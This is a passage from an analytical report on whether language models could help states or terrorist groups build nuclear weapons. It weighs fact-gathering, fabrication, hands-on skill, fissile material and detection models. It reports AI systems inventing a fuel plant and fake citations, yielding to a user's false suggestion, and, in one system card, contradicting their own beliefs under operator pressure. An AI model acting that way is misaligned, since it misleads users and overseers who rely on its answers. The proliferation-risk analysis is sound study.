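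The simplest way is to have the model gather scattered public facts. Morland had to know what to look for, and Warren treated this skill as part of what made the article dangerous. Language models now have some of that skill and can apply it to more text than any journalist could read. Models can gain it without their makers intending it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* points out that companies have a commercial reason to make general-purpose models good at mathematics, programming and science, and that the same abilities help someone with a weapons project. It is more pessimistic than Khlaaf, and suggests that models trained on open literature may soon do the work of some of the skilled people whom a weapons programme would otherwise have to hire.

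Gathering public facts would most help terrorist groups and governments at an early stage of a programme, because they lack experts of their own. Zhang and Henderson recall John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who in 1976 designed a bomb on paper from public information. Phillips wanted to show that the government should guard its plutonium better, and reasoned that if a below-average physics student could design a bomb, almost any intelligent person could. The government classified his design. Zhang and Henderson expect models to come closer to breaching secrecy law as their abilities approach those of such a student.

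But critics said nobody had shown that Phillips's design would work, and Wellerstein says the same of Livermore's. A terrorist group with a better design would still need to get the fissile material. A government with an industrial base and time to spare might gain more because, as Warren said in 1979, it would waste fewer years on ideas that fail.

A state can also train a model on its own data, and Khlaaf's argument implies that the governments with the best data can make the best models for weapons work. Khlaaf and colleagues report that commercial AI companies are already working with governments to retrain their models on military data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) records a discussion among more than 60 specialists, who thought that AI could automate parts of nuclear weapons research that have a lot of data, naming simulations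 of explosions, the ageing of warheads, and safety.

The states with that kind of data are mostly the nine that already have nuclear weapons. A model trained on it might help them maintain or improve their warheads, which could matter for an arms race, but it would not add a tenth nuclear-armed state. A government that has never had a weapons programme has no archive to train on, and one that has come part of the way, as Iraq had by 1991, would have a partial archive. The specialists regarded research as one of the less risky uses of AI in the nuclear field, and were far more worried about AI that advises leaders on decisions.

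Some scholars doubt that governments would manage even this well. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* cites an argument that states have often struggled to fit new technologies into nuclear programmes because the technologies were complex and the institutions weak. The paper argues that AI is different because it is so widely used that most governments will already have people who know how to work with it, much as Ukraine could recruit drone pilots from hobby drone racers.

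A model trained on a state's secrets also creates a new way for those secrets to leak. Khlaaf and colleagues describe attacks in which outsiders recover parts of a model's training data by studying its answers. A weapons laboratory would presumably keep such a model on a closed network, as it does its documents. But if someone stole the model, or a government gave it to an ally, the recipient would have a version of the laboratory's archive that could answer questions. A new state could then acquire nuclear weapons, regardless of what commercial models were trained on.

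Finally, a user can give the model stolen documents that were not in its training data. In practice, only a state with a capable intelligence service, an insider at a weapons laboratory, or a group backed by one of these could get such documents, which would rule out most terrorist groups.

Documents alone have never been enough, as Frank told officials at his briefings in the 1960s. Many people after the Second World War believed that the secret of the atomic bomb would fit on a few pieces of paper. Frank accepted that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but thought that most technical people would find it much harder to pass on knowledge and understanding. Part of the difficulty he had in mind was a lack of practical skill, and part was having nobody to ask. A language model might narrow the gap between basic facts and understanding, because it can translate a document, explain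 unfamiliar terms and answer follow-up questions.

Stolen papers are also likely to be incomplete, and whoever has them may not know what is missing. An honest expert would tell them the papers are incomplete, but a model might make up the missing part.

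## Fabricated facts and references

In *ChatGPT*, Pan (2023) published a conversation in which the chatbot invented a nuclear fuel plant and then invented references for it. Yanliang Pan, then studying nonproliferation at the Middlebury Institute in California, had asked which companies could make fuel for the VVER, a Russian type of power reactor. The answer included real companies, such as Russia's TVEL, the American firm Westinghouse and France's Framatome, but also "TVEL-Kazakhstan", a nonexistent subsidiary that supposedly had its own fuel plant.

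When Pan asked for a source, ChatGPT cited two web pages that did not exist. One was supposedly on TVEL's website and had an access date of 24 February 2023, although ChatGPT could not open web pages at the time. The other was attributed to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works on nuclear security. Pan replied that the page was missing and asked for a source with a quotation. ChatGPT then cited two more pages that did not exist and gave a statement attributed to the plant's general director, praising the "high level of development of nuclear energy in Kazakhstan". Kazakhstan had no working nuclear power station in 2023. In answer to a further question, ChatGPT gave a founding year (2007), a headquarters in Astana, a site in the town of Stepnogorsk and a capacity of up to 120 tons of fuel a year.

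Pan then objected that Stepnogorsk had no such plant. ChatGPT apologised and said the plant was in Ust-Kamenogorsk, where Kazakhstan does have a fuel plant. As a test, Pan falsely suggested that the country had two. ChatGPT agreed and said the second was in Stepnogorsk, this time naming Kazakhstan's state uranium company as its owner. When Pan explained the test, ChatGPT agreed that there was only one plant.

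Pan worried mainly about researchers and officials who might accidentally pick up such details, and thought that even very knowledgeable experts might start doubting their own memories. Someone trying to build a weapon would have the same problem, with more to lose. Because this was one conversation with an early chatbot, it is good evidence of the kind of mistake a model can make, but not of how often models make it. The chatbot also got a surprising number of facts right when Pan asked about arms control treaties between the United States and Russia.

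### Why models make things up

ChatGPT could only calculate which words were likely to come next, and it had no list of fuel plants to check. "TVEL-Kazakhstan" is a likely name because companies often name subsidiaries this way and Kazakhstan mines more uranium than any other country. Web addresses and references also follow patterns, and a model sees enough of them in training to produce a new one in the correct format.

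A model can learn from thousands of company profiles that a founding year usually follows the words "was established in", but it can learn a particular company's founding year only from text about that company. If the training data has no such text, a year is still the most likely continuation, because company profiles rarely include an admission that the writer doesn't know.

Once the invented plant was in the conversation, it became part of the text the model was continuing, so later answers built on it. Pan's objections became part of that text too. An apology and a correction often follow a complaint, justified or not, which may be why ChatGPT conceded both when Pan was right and when Pan was bluffing.

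Training after the prediction stage could stop this, but it has often made the problem worse. People who rate answers tend to like confident and agreeable ones. Pan quotes OpenAI's admission that there was "currently no source of truth" in this part of ChatGPT's training. A rater who didn't know about Kazakh fuel plants might therefore well have preferred the detailed false answer to "I don't know".

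Marking schemes can have the same effect. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for saying "I don't know". A model with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining, so it scores best by always guessing. Developers who reward a model only for right answers in training also encourage it to guess.

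Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, discourages guessing in its AA-Omniscience benchmark by deducting a point for each wrong answer. If *p* is the chance of being right, a guess earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average, so guessing raises the average score only when *p* is above one half. If the penalty were nine points, *p* would have to be above 90 per cent.

Someone working with explosives would want something like the nine-point penalty, but most customers probably would not, because a model trained under it would decline to answer many questions where they would be happy with a decent guess. So although developers can reduce fabrication by changing what they reward, they have a commercial reason not to reduce it as much as a weapons builder would like.

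### How fabrication is supposed to protect against weapons

Fabrication is a barrier to weapons work only if errors are frequent, the user cannot spot them, and the work tolerates few of them. A physicist who notices a model's mistakes loses little more than time, and a mistake does little harm in a task that is easy to repeat.

The argument seems to fit nuclear weapons work well. Models fabricate most where public text lacks detail, and much of the detail relevant to weapons work is not public. Pan caught the invented fuel plant only by already knowing that Kazakhstan had just one, which a novice would not have known. An error in weapons work could injure someone, ruin scarce material, or produce a device that does nothing.

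Stewart warned in 2024 against relying on models for safety-critical tasks, partly because they fabricate information. In his framework, fabrication is a "built-in" protection against misuse, unlike classifiers and other protections that companies add on purpose. To illustrate fabrication, he had an image generator draw a control room for his paper's cover, and the text on the control room's screens was gibberish.

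Stewart expected that these protections might disappear, and there is good reason to agree. Companies try to maintain their classifiers, but they are trying to eliminate fabrication because legitimate users such as doctors, lawyers and programmers dislike it. Fabrication is therefore a poor protection to rely on, and judgements about it from 2023 or 2024 need checking against current models.

### Basic arithmetic

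In Gault's 2025 article in WIRED, Khlaaf gave basic arithmetic as an example of what language models get wrong. That was a fair criticism of the first chatbots, which did arithmetic by predicting the next piece of text, as they did when writing sentences. Their training data included 7 × 8 many times, so they could repeat the answer, but it probably didn't include the product of two particular six-digit numbers.

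The skeptical argument can no longer rely on models being bad at arithmetic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model also set a record on the mathematics index of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

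These tests cover advanced mathematics, and many good mathematicians are careless at arithmetic. But a model that works as an agent can do arithmetic by writing and running a short program, which will multiply six-digit numbers correctly every time.

Arithmetic was never the best example, because a novice can easily check it with a calculator. It is much harder to tell whether a model has chosen the right equation or put the right numbers into it. If one of the numbers is invented, like the 120 tons of fuel a year from Stepnogorsk, the result will be wrong even if the arithmetic is flawless.

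### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on factual questions about business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly right answers and questions the model declined. The rate is meant to measure how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

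The rate differs greatly between companies. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave November 2026 rates of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for its cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4 per cent. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, gave a rate of 11 per cent for Google's stronger Gemini 4 Carbon when the model was released in October. On the benchmark's current list, Carbon has a rate of 4 per cent at medium effort.

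The hallucination rate is not the share of a model's answers that are false, though people often read it that way. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which has the best overall score on the benchmark, gets 79 per cent of the questions right. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it must get about 12 per cent wrong. It declines or gets partly right the other 9 per cent. The table compares it with an invented model that is cautious and knows much less.

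| Out of 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Cautious model (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 79 | 30 |
| Wrong | 12 | 7 |
| Declined or partly right | 9 | 63 |
| Hallucination rate | 12 of 21, or 57% | 7 of 70, or 10% |
| Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | 12 of 91, or 13% | 7 of 37, or 19% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a much higher hallucination rate, but someone who acts on its answers will be misled less often because it answers many more questions correctly. A model can also have a low rate because it declines to answer nearly every question, which may be why LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the list, at 8 per cent.

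A model can be both cautious and knowledgeable. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that Carbon has the lowest rate among models that get at least 45 per cent of the questions right. If Carbon gets 45 of 100 questions right, a rate of 4.2 per cent means about two wrong answers, so fewer than one in twenty of its answers would be false. This seriously weakens the premise that models make up what they don't know, since one of the best models available mostly declines to answer instead.

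These figures have other limits as evidence about weapons. The benchmark has no questions about weapon design, and a model's record on law or business may be a poor guide to its record on a subject where most of the detail is secret. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so error rates on the benchmark are probably higher than in everyday use. A wrong answer may also be a mistake the model learned from its training data rather than a guess, and the public literature on nuclear weapons contains many mistakes.

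The rate also doesn't count omissions. In a separate test on software questions, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol was more likely than its predecessor to leave out key facts. In a long technical project, a missing warning could do as much damage as a false statement, and it is harder to notice because the reader has no statement to check.

Progress has been fast but uneven. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Two months later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 59 per cent, but the questions had changed in between, so the last two figures are hard to compare.

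Anthropic's results are mixed as well. Its *System Card* (2026), published in September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the public questions from AA-Omniscience without web search or documents, so the model had to answer from what it had learned. Mythos 5.1 was better than the older Mythos 5 at most other things, but it was no more reliable on this test. Its net score was 0.57, slightly below that of Mythos 5, though the gap was within the margin of error. It declined fewer questions than Mythos 5 and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

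A false suggestion from Pan was enough to change the answer. Anthropic tested for a similar problem by checking whether a model would contradict its own stated belief when the user or the operator's instructions pushed it to. Mythos 5.1 did worse than other recent Claude models, and sometimes wrote that the moon landing was fake even though its reasoning identified the claim as false. Most of the decline occurred when the pressure came from operators' instructions, whereas Pan was an ordinary user. In Anthropic's wider audit, Mythos 5.1 flattered users less than earlier models and was much less likely to misreport what was in a file or a request.

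The closed-book condition matters a lot here because most people who use a model for serious work now give it a search tool, which lets it open a page before citing it. An agent that did so would have found out about TVEL-Kazakhstan's missing pages before Pan did. Search helps less with unpublished facts, which the skeptical argument mostly relies on.

### Right once, or right every time

Models also make mistakes on questions that they usually get right. If a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 97 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, the chance of five right answers in a row is only about 86 per cent. Someone who asks it once will probably get a right answer and may conclude that it is reliable.

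Solving a research problem once shows that a model can do it, but someone relying on the model for a dangerous procedure needs it to be right the time they use it.

### How small errors add up

A project with many steps can fail even if each step is very likely to go well. Suppose a task has 100 steps, a model gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, the model would complete the task only about 37 per cent of the time (0.99^100).

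Now suppose somebody checks each step and corrects nine errors in ten. The chance that an error survives a given step falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and the chance of completing all 100 steps without an uncorrected error rises to about 90 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for a worse model and a better one.

| Each step right | 100 steps, no checking | 100 steps, nine errors in ten caught |
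|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 37% |
| 99% | 37% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 99% |

A user who catches nine in ten of a model's errors is left with as many errors as a user who catches none but whose model makes a tenth as many. This ability to check the work is a large part of the difference between an expert and a novice, and tests of the model alone won't measure it.

An agent that writes a program can run it, read the error message and try again, so it can finish tasks with hundreds of steps even though it makes mistakes throughout. Most of these mistakes show up within seconds and are easy to fix. Agents' success at programming is therefore weak evidence that they would do well in a project where mistakes stay hidden for months.

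The calculation is rough, and some of its assumptions make long tasks look harder than they are. Many errors are harmless, and errors tend to cluster. If all of a model's mistakes came from one factual error that spoiled every step of one project in a hundred, 99 per cent of steps would be right on average, and 99 projects in a hundred would succeed.

Clustering makes checking harder, though. A model that checks its own work will often miss a mistake caused by false information in the model, because the check relies on the same information. Random mistakes are easier to catch because a second attempt will probably produce a different answer.

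People can also try again. If two independent attempts each have a 37 per cent chance of success, there is a 60 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. But this helps only someone who can tell which attempt worked and has the means to make a second one.

### Who can check, and against what

Whether a novice can check a model's output depends on the kind of error. A novice can check a sum with a calculator and a reference with a web browser. They can check a published fact by comparing several sources, though Pan feared that this would become much harder if invented details entered serious research. Running a program shows only that it works, and a simulation can run perfectly even if its physics is slightly wrong.

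People often fail to check even when checking is easy. According to Voss, by June 2026 a public tracker had counted 1,598 American court cases involving citations invented by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. One court ordered lawyers to pay more than $110,000 for submitting 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. Lawyers have training, databases of real cases and a strong professional reason to look things up. The increase is partly because many more lawyers now use AI, and the figure doesn't measure how many citations were correct. Still, there is little reason to assume that a terrorist group would check more carefully than lawyers do.

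These errors were discovered because court decisions have complete records, so anyone can look for a case and fail to find it. Weapons work has no comparable public record. A group with a member who had seen the secret measurements could check a model's claims against them, but it would also need the model less.

A novice could ask several models the same question, or ask one model repeatedly, and compare the answers. This is a reasonable way to catch guesses, because a model that makes up a number will often make up a different one next time. It works less well within a single conversation. ChatGPT placed the invented plant in Stepnogorsk several times in a row, since each answer built on the previous one. Comparing answers fails when the models have all learned the same mistake from the same books. The novice would then see them agree and probably become more confident in something false.

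Governments are much better able to catch fabrications. A state programme has scientists who can recognise an implausible answer and laboratories where they can make their own measurements. It can test many parts separately without setting off a nuclear explosion, although it still cannot be sure how the whole weapon would perform. For such a programme, fabrication is mostly a nuisance, as it is for any other engineering organisation that uses AI. The second premise therefore gives little reassurance about states, and any reassurance has to come from how much their experts already know.

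Fabrication remains a real obstacle mainly for a small group without experts, which has the most to learn from a model and the fewest ways to find its errors. Better models will help such a group even if it never learns to check their answers, because when a model declines to answer, the group at least knows what it is missing. But on questions that only an experiment could settle, a model that fabricates less would just leave the group without an answer.

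## Hands-on skill and fissile material

The third premise of the skeptical argument is that text cannot supply hands-on skill or fissile material. With enough trial and error, people can acquire the skill but not the material.

### Skill that nobody has written down

The physicist Edward Teller said that Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, told him to stay away from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would hardly be a challenge. The laboratory eventually employed several thousand people, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

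In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) concluded from the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections that designing nuclear weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge. Their definition, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, covers skill that nobody has yet put into words and skill that perhaps nobody can, so people have to learn it from one another or work it out again. They told the Wigner story in a shorter version of the argument for the British newspaper The Independent.

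MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore concluded that nuclear weapons would be uninvented, in an important but qualified sense, if every country stopped designing them and the last designers retired without training successors. Libraries would still have the physics, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to rediscover much of what the designers had known. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) uses the same idea, counting the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

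If documents are not enough for trained physicists, a model that learned from documents presumably lacks some of the necessary knowledge too. According to Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), the American laboratories took about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and even at the height of the Cold War they had only about 50 people at that level. The people who machined the materials and assembled the weapons had skills of their own.

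The best evidence for the importance of hands-on skill comes from Livermore, which the United States opened as its second weapons laboratory in 1952. Its first two tests failed even though its designers could read everything Los Alamos had written down. One explosion was too weak to bring down the test tower. A lack of secrets or material cannot explain these failures. But the laboratory had deliberately tried designs unlike those of Los Alamos, and a more experienced team might also have failed with them.

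Other cases are harder to interpret. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union documents from the American project, but the Soviets still took four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had. Dennis thinks they had to reinvent the Americans' tacit knowledge. They also had to build an entire nuclear industry in that time, so a lack of material may explain the delay better than a lack of skill. According to news reports, China gave Pakistan a bomb blueprint and enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982. Dennis writes that the gift apparently did little to speed up Pakistan's own bomb.

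### A delay or a barrier

The Soviet Union, Britain and Pakistan lacked the Americans' experience, but they acquired their own and built nuclear weapons. The three physicists in the Nth Country Experiment produced a plausible design on paper without ever having worked on a weapon. Dennis accepts these counterexamples and calls missing tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. A programme without it fails more often in its early stages, costs more and takes longer, which gives other governments time to respond.

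A task can also come to require less skill when manufacturers build that skill into equipment. When biologists first used PCR, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Now laboratories buy a machine and train people to use it. Similarly, physicists in the 1930s struggled to build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, without someone who had worked with its inventor. Companies today can buy an accelerator for their factories.

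Language models might also help with skill that could be written down but mostly hasn't been. In many trades, the advice that experienced workers give beginners is scattered across complaints on internet forums, service manuals and answers to other people's questions. A model can collect this advice and apply it to a particular problem. This works much better for common laboratory techniques than for weapons work, where few people have the relevant experience and those who do are not allowed to talk about it. Collecting advice would not help with the physical part of tacit knowledge, such as a steady hand.

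A delay also hurts terrorist groups more than governments. A government can pay for five extra years of mistakes if nobody stops it, but a terrorist group that has to hide, keep its members and raise money may well not last that long. The objection is therefore right that skill is not an absolute barrier, but skill remains a serious obstacle for small groups.

### What volunteers could do in a laboratory

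Researchers have not published a comparable experiment on nuclear weapons skills, and the nearest measurements come from biology. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot study at Los Alamos in which ten employees with no experience of biological laboratory work tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body converts into insulin. Five had the internet and ChatGPT o1, a model that works through a problem before answering, and the other five had only the internet. The task took three days, and anyone who failed could try once more.

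| | ChatGPT and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 5 | 5 |
| Finished at the first attempt | 3 | 1 |
| Finished after up to two attempts | 4 | 3 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the product | 3 | 2 |

The group with ChatGPT did better on every measure, but the study was far too small to establish much. If ChatGPT made no difference and four of the ten volunteers would have succeeded at the first attempt anyway, chance would put at least three of those four in the ChatGPT group about a quarter of the time. The experimenters also helped volunteers who got stuck, which probably raised the success rate in both groups and may have hidden some of the difference between them. They concluded that the task was too easy to separate the groups well, and that studies like theirs should focus on how people use AI rather than on statistical significance.

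An earlier version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The o1 model seemed to fix this, but volunteers complained that reading its long answers slowed down the work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run in the summer of 2025. In it, 153 novices had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to learn a series of tasks resembling the steps of making a virus. Half could use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. In the group with models, 5.2 per cent did, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with the internet alone.

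These percentages represent four people and five people, too few to rule out a real benefit. Pooling the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62 times. Participants with models also tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

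Both groups of participants rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single language model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold a tool. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to the models came to see them as less useful, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have helped.

Models help novices far more with work done on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy on written and programming problems in biology from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The contrast with the laboratory trial fits the skeptics' view that answering questions and working with one's hands are separate problems, though differences in tasks and participants limit the comparison. The models of mid-2025 are also well out of date by December 2026, so a new trial might find a larger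 effect.

### From bacteria to bombs

There are reasons not to apply these results directly to nuclear weapons. The Los Alamos researchers point out that ordinary laboratories have the equipment and supplies for much of biology, so skill is one of the main things keeping novices from biological weapons. With nuclear weapons, controls on material stop most people long before their skill matters. Both experiments also gave participants everything they needed, and a novice with a nuclear project would not get that help.

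Participants in the larger trial could also repeat each task as often as they liked. Bacteria grow overnight, and people learn skills much faster when they can quickly see what went wrong. A weapons programme with very little fissile material cannot practise on it so freely, and some mistakes could injure or kill the people making them.

The volunteers and the models could both draw on an enormous public literature about standard laboratory methods, but the literature on practical weapons work is thin. This suggests that a model would help a novice even less with building a bomb than with laboratory work on bacteria.

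Language models may help a government more than they helped the beginners in these experiments, who worked alone. A state would employ experienced machinists, chemists and engineers, who already have skills close to the ones they need and can tell when an answer is nonsense. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts benefit more from models for this reason.

### Why the material comes first

A team with all the necessary skills still needs fissile material, which a language model cannot supply. Bajema and Zarka consider getting and processing this material the fundamental challenge of a nuclear weapons programme. They think that AI might help design components, run simulations and plan maintenance, but that it does not significantly reduce the programme's overall cost or risk.

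Producing fissile material is slow even with enormous resources. According to Dennis, after a year of operation the wartime American plants had produced only enough enriched uranium for the single bomb dropped on Hiroshima. A perfect description of such a plant would save its builders some mistakes, but they would still have to find a site, build the plant, hire and train a workforce, obtain export-controlled equipment, and run the plant for a long time.

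Such plants are also hard to hide. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* explains that making fissile material either requires large, visible installations or releases traces that monitors can detect, whereas people could do the final work on a weapon in a small laboratory. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore concentrates on material. Its inspectors visit declared civilian sites, check operating records, and use seals and cameras to detect missing material. Governments also use satellite images and intercepted communications.

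IAEA inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme until 1991. The agency later gained wider powers of inspection, but only in countries that agree to them.

Someone who cannot make fissile material has to steal or buy it. A model could help with more than physics here, since planning a crime partly involves gathering information. Bajema and Zarka mention reconnaissance as one way AI might help a terrorist group. But there has to be material available to steal, and the people guarding it can use AI too. The smuggling study by Amazon and Nemesys Insights found no meaningful uplift, even though its task assumed that someone already had the material.

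### Groups that tried

The known attempts by terrorist groups partly support the argument about material. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientifically trained members, and it sought uranium and experienced people, but it did not get enough of either. A language model might most obviously have helped al-Qaeda with its design work, but the group never had the material to make a better design useful.

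Aum turned to chemical weapons instead, and in 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. This fits Bajema and Zarka's point that a group compares a nuclear project with the alternatives. A model that made nuclear physics easier to understand would not have changed the comparison much, because the uranium would have been just as hard to get.

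Two failures are a small sample, however. Since both groups failed early, nobody knows whether they could have completed the later stages if they had been given the material. The record also includes only attempts that came to light, and it predates capable language models.

Groups like these might get further if a nuclear-armed state collapsed or an insider sold part of its stockpile. They would then have the fissile material that text cannot supply, but would still face problems of design, skill and organisation. A language model could matter much more to a terrorist group in that situation than it does today, although the group would still have little material to practise with and few ways to check the model's output.

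### What the experts in the Vienna study thought

Experiments on weapons programmes are mostly impossible, so Bajema and Zarka asked people who know about such programmes. Their year-long study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation was published in September 2025. They reviewed the literature and conducted interviews, then used both to write a survey of about 150 questions on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They then discussed the results at a workshop with people from government, universities and industry. Most core questions on nuclear weapons received between 20 and 42 answers.

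The experts broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser". It can speed up many parts of a weapons programme, but it helps people who already have expertise and resources much more than novices. On nuclear weapons, most thought AI could assist with simulation and modelling where good data exist. They doubted that it would be useful for making the most specialised parts, and they considered the need for tacit knowledge and the complexity of production to be lasting limits. Across all three kinds of weapon, they saw the greatest near-term effects in planning and disinformation.

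This is informed opinion, and it has limits as evidence. The experts were not randomly chosen. Bajema and Zarka preferred people who advise governments, and most came from the United States and its allies. Even with random selection, if 14 of 20 experts agreed with a statement, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way. The published summary reports results in phrases such as "most respondents", which could mean a narrow majority or near unanimity. The experts also read much of the same literature and attend some of the same meetings, so agreement among 40 of them is weaker evidence than 40 independent observations.

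A bigger problem is that the respondents were judging the AI of 2025 or earlier. Some of their reasons for doubt, such as the tendency of public models to mislead users with false answers, have weakened since then. Others, such as the need for plutonium, still mostly hold, because a better model does not supply the material. Bajema and Zarka acknowledge that their assessment could change quickly, and that AI combined with capable robots might take over some of the hands-on work.

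In the biology trial, subject specialists and people with a strong record in forecasting overestimated how well novices would do, and especially how much AI would help them. Before the results came in, they predicted that 12 per cent of participants with only the internet, and 27 per cent of those with models, would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were about 7 and 5 per cent respectively.

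### When a state can make its own material

The strongest reply to the third premise is that AI could help a government make fissile material before other countries can stop it. Text cannot supply the material, but a state with enough engineers and money can build the plants to make it. Other countries have often hindered such efforts by finding out in time to act. The world learned of Iran's undeclared facilities in 2002, and Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007. AI could weaken the material barrier if it made a secret programme quicker, smaller or easier to conceal.

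David Allison and Stephen Herzog, the political scientists who wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, built a mathematical model of this contest. It has nothing to do with language models internally. It is a set of equations with two scores, one for how well a state can evade detection, P, and one for how well the rest of the world can detect it, D. The gap between them at time *t*, in years, is

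RAI(*t*) = P(*t*) − D(*t*)

where RAI stands for "Relative Advantage Index". Allison and Herzog start P at 20 and D at 50, so the detectors begin 30 points ahead. The units are arbitrary, and only the gap matters.

The evader's score follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off:

P(*t*) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−*gt*))

Here *g* is the growth rate and 120 is the ceiling. The detectors' score rises in steps, because governments tend to improve their monitoring after a crisis and then leave it alone. It rises by 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven, and ends at 59.

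Another equation turns the gap into the probability that the world detects a secret attempt:

Probability of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

The 0.1 means that there is always at least a 10 per cent chance of discovery, however good the evader becomes. The rest of the formula behaves almost like a switch:

| Evader's lead in points | Probability of detection |
|---|---|
| −10 | 98% |
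| −5 | 89% |
| 0 | 55% |
| 5 | 21% |
| 10 | 12% |

The last input to the model is the rate at which states make secret attempts. Allison and Herzog use 0.05 a year, or one attempt every twenty years. They get this figure from the assumption that about ten technically advanced states each have a 0.5 per cent chance of starting one in any year. As a check, they count two new secret programmes discovered between 1991 and 2024, which gives a rate of about 0.06 a year. That count leaves out any programme that nobody discovered.

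Let R be the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years, which is the rate of attempts times the probability of escaping detection, summed over that period. The probability of at least one undetected attempt is then 1 − e^(−R).

### A worked scenario

In the mildest scenario, which Allison and Herzog call "Limited AI", *g* is 0.23, so the evader's score, P, would double every three years without a ceiling. After about 6.3 years, P reaches 55, the detectors' score between years three and seven. Detectors catch almost every attempt before then and almost none afterwards.

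This makes the result easy to check by hand. In a year when the evader is well ahead, the expected number of undetected attempts is about 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. The evader is ahead for the last 3.7 years of the decade, so the expected total is 3.7 × 0.045, or about 0.17. Allison and Herzog report the same figure for R, which corresponds to a 16 per cent chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years.

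They then ask what would happen if governments invested heavily in detection. In this version, the detectors gain 12 points in year one and 10 more in each of years three and six, ending at 82, and each point of advantage has a larger effect. The table shows their results and when the evader overtakes the detectors, a time calculated from their equations.

| Scenario | Evader's doubling time without a ceiling | Evader overtakes with ordinary upgrades | R with ordinary upgrades | R with heavy investment |
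|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 3 years | Year 6.3 | 0.17 | 0.003 |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | Year 4.4 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | Year 1.1 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

Heavy investment nearly eliminates the risk when AI improves slowly, but it has almost no effect when AI improves fast. In the fastest scenario, the upgrades delay the evader's lead by only about four months.

Allison and Herzog also consider a case in which success encourages imitation. The rate of attempts then rises to as much as four times its normal level once the evader's lead is about 40 points or more. With fast AI and ordinary upgrades, R rises to 1.44, a 76 per cent chance of at least one undetected attempt in a decade. Heavy investment lowers that chance to 59 per cent. They conclude that if AI advances this quickly, controlling the technology and giving states fewer reasons to want the bomb would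 achieve more than better detectors.

### How much of the result is built in

The ceilings on the scores largely decide the outcome of the fast scenario. The evader's score can reach 120, while the detectors' never exceeds 82 even with heavy investment, so an evader that grows fast enough is bound to take the lead early and keep it. If the evader's ceiling were 80, the same investment would put the detectors back in front from year six. Allison and Herzog tested other ceilings, but only between 100 and 140, all well above the detectors' best score.

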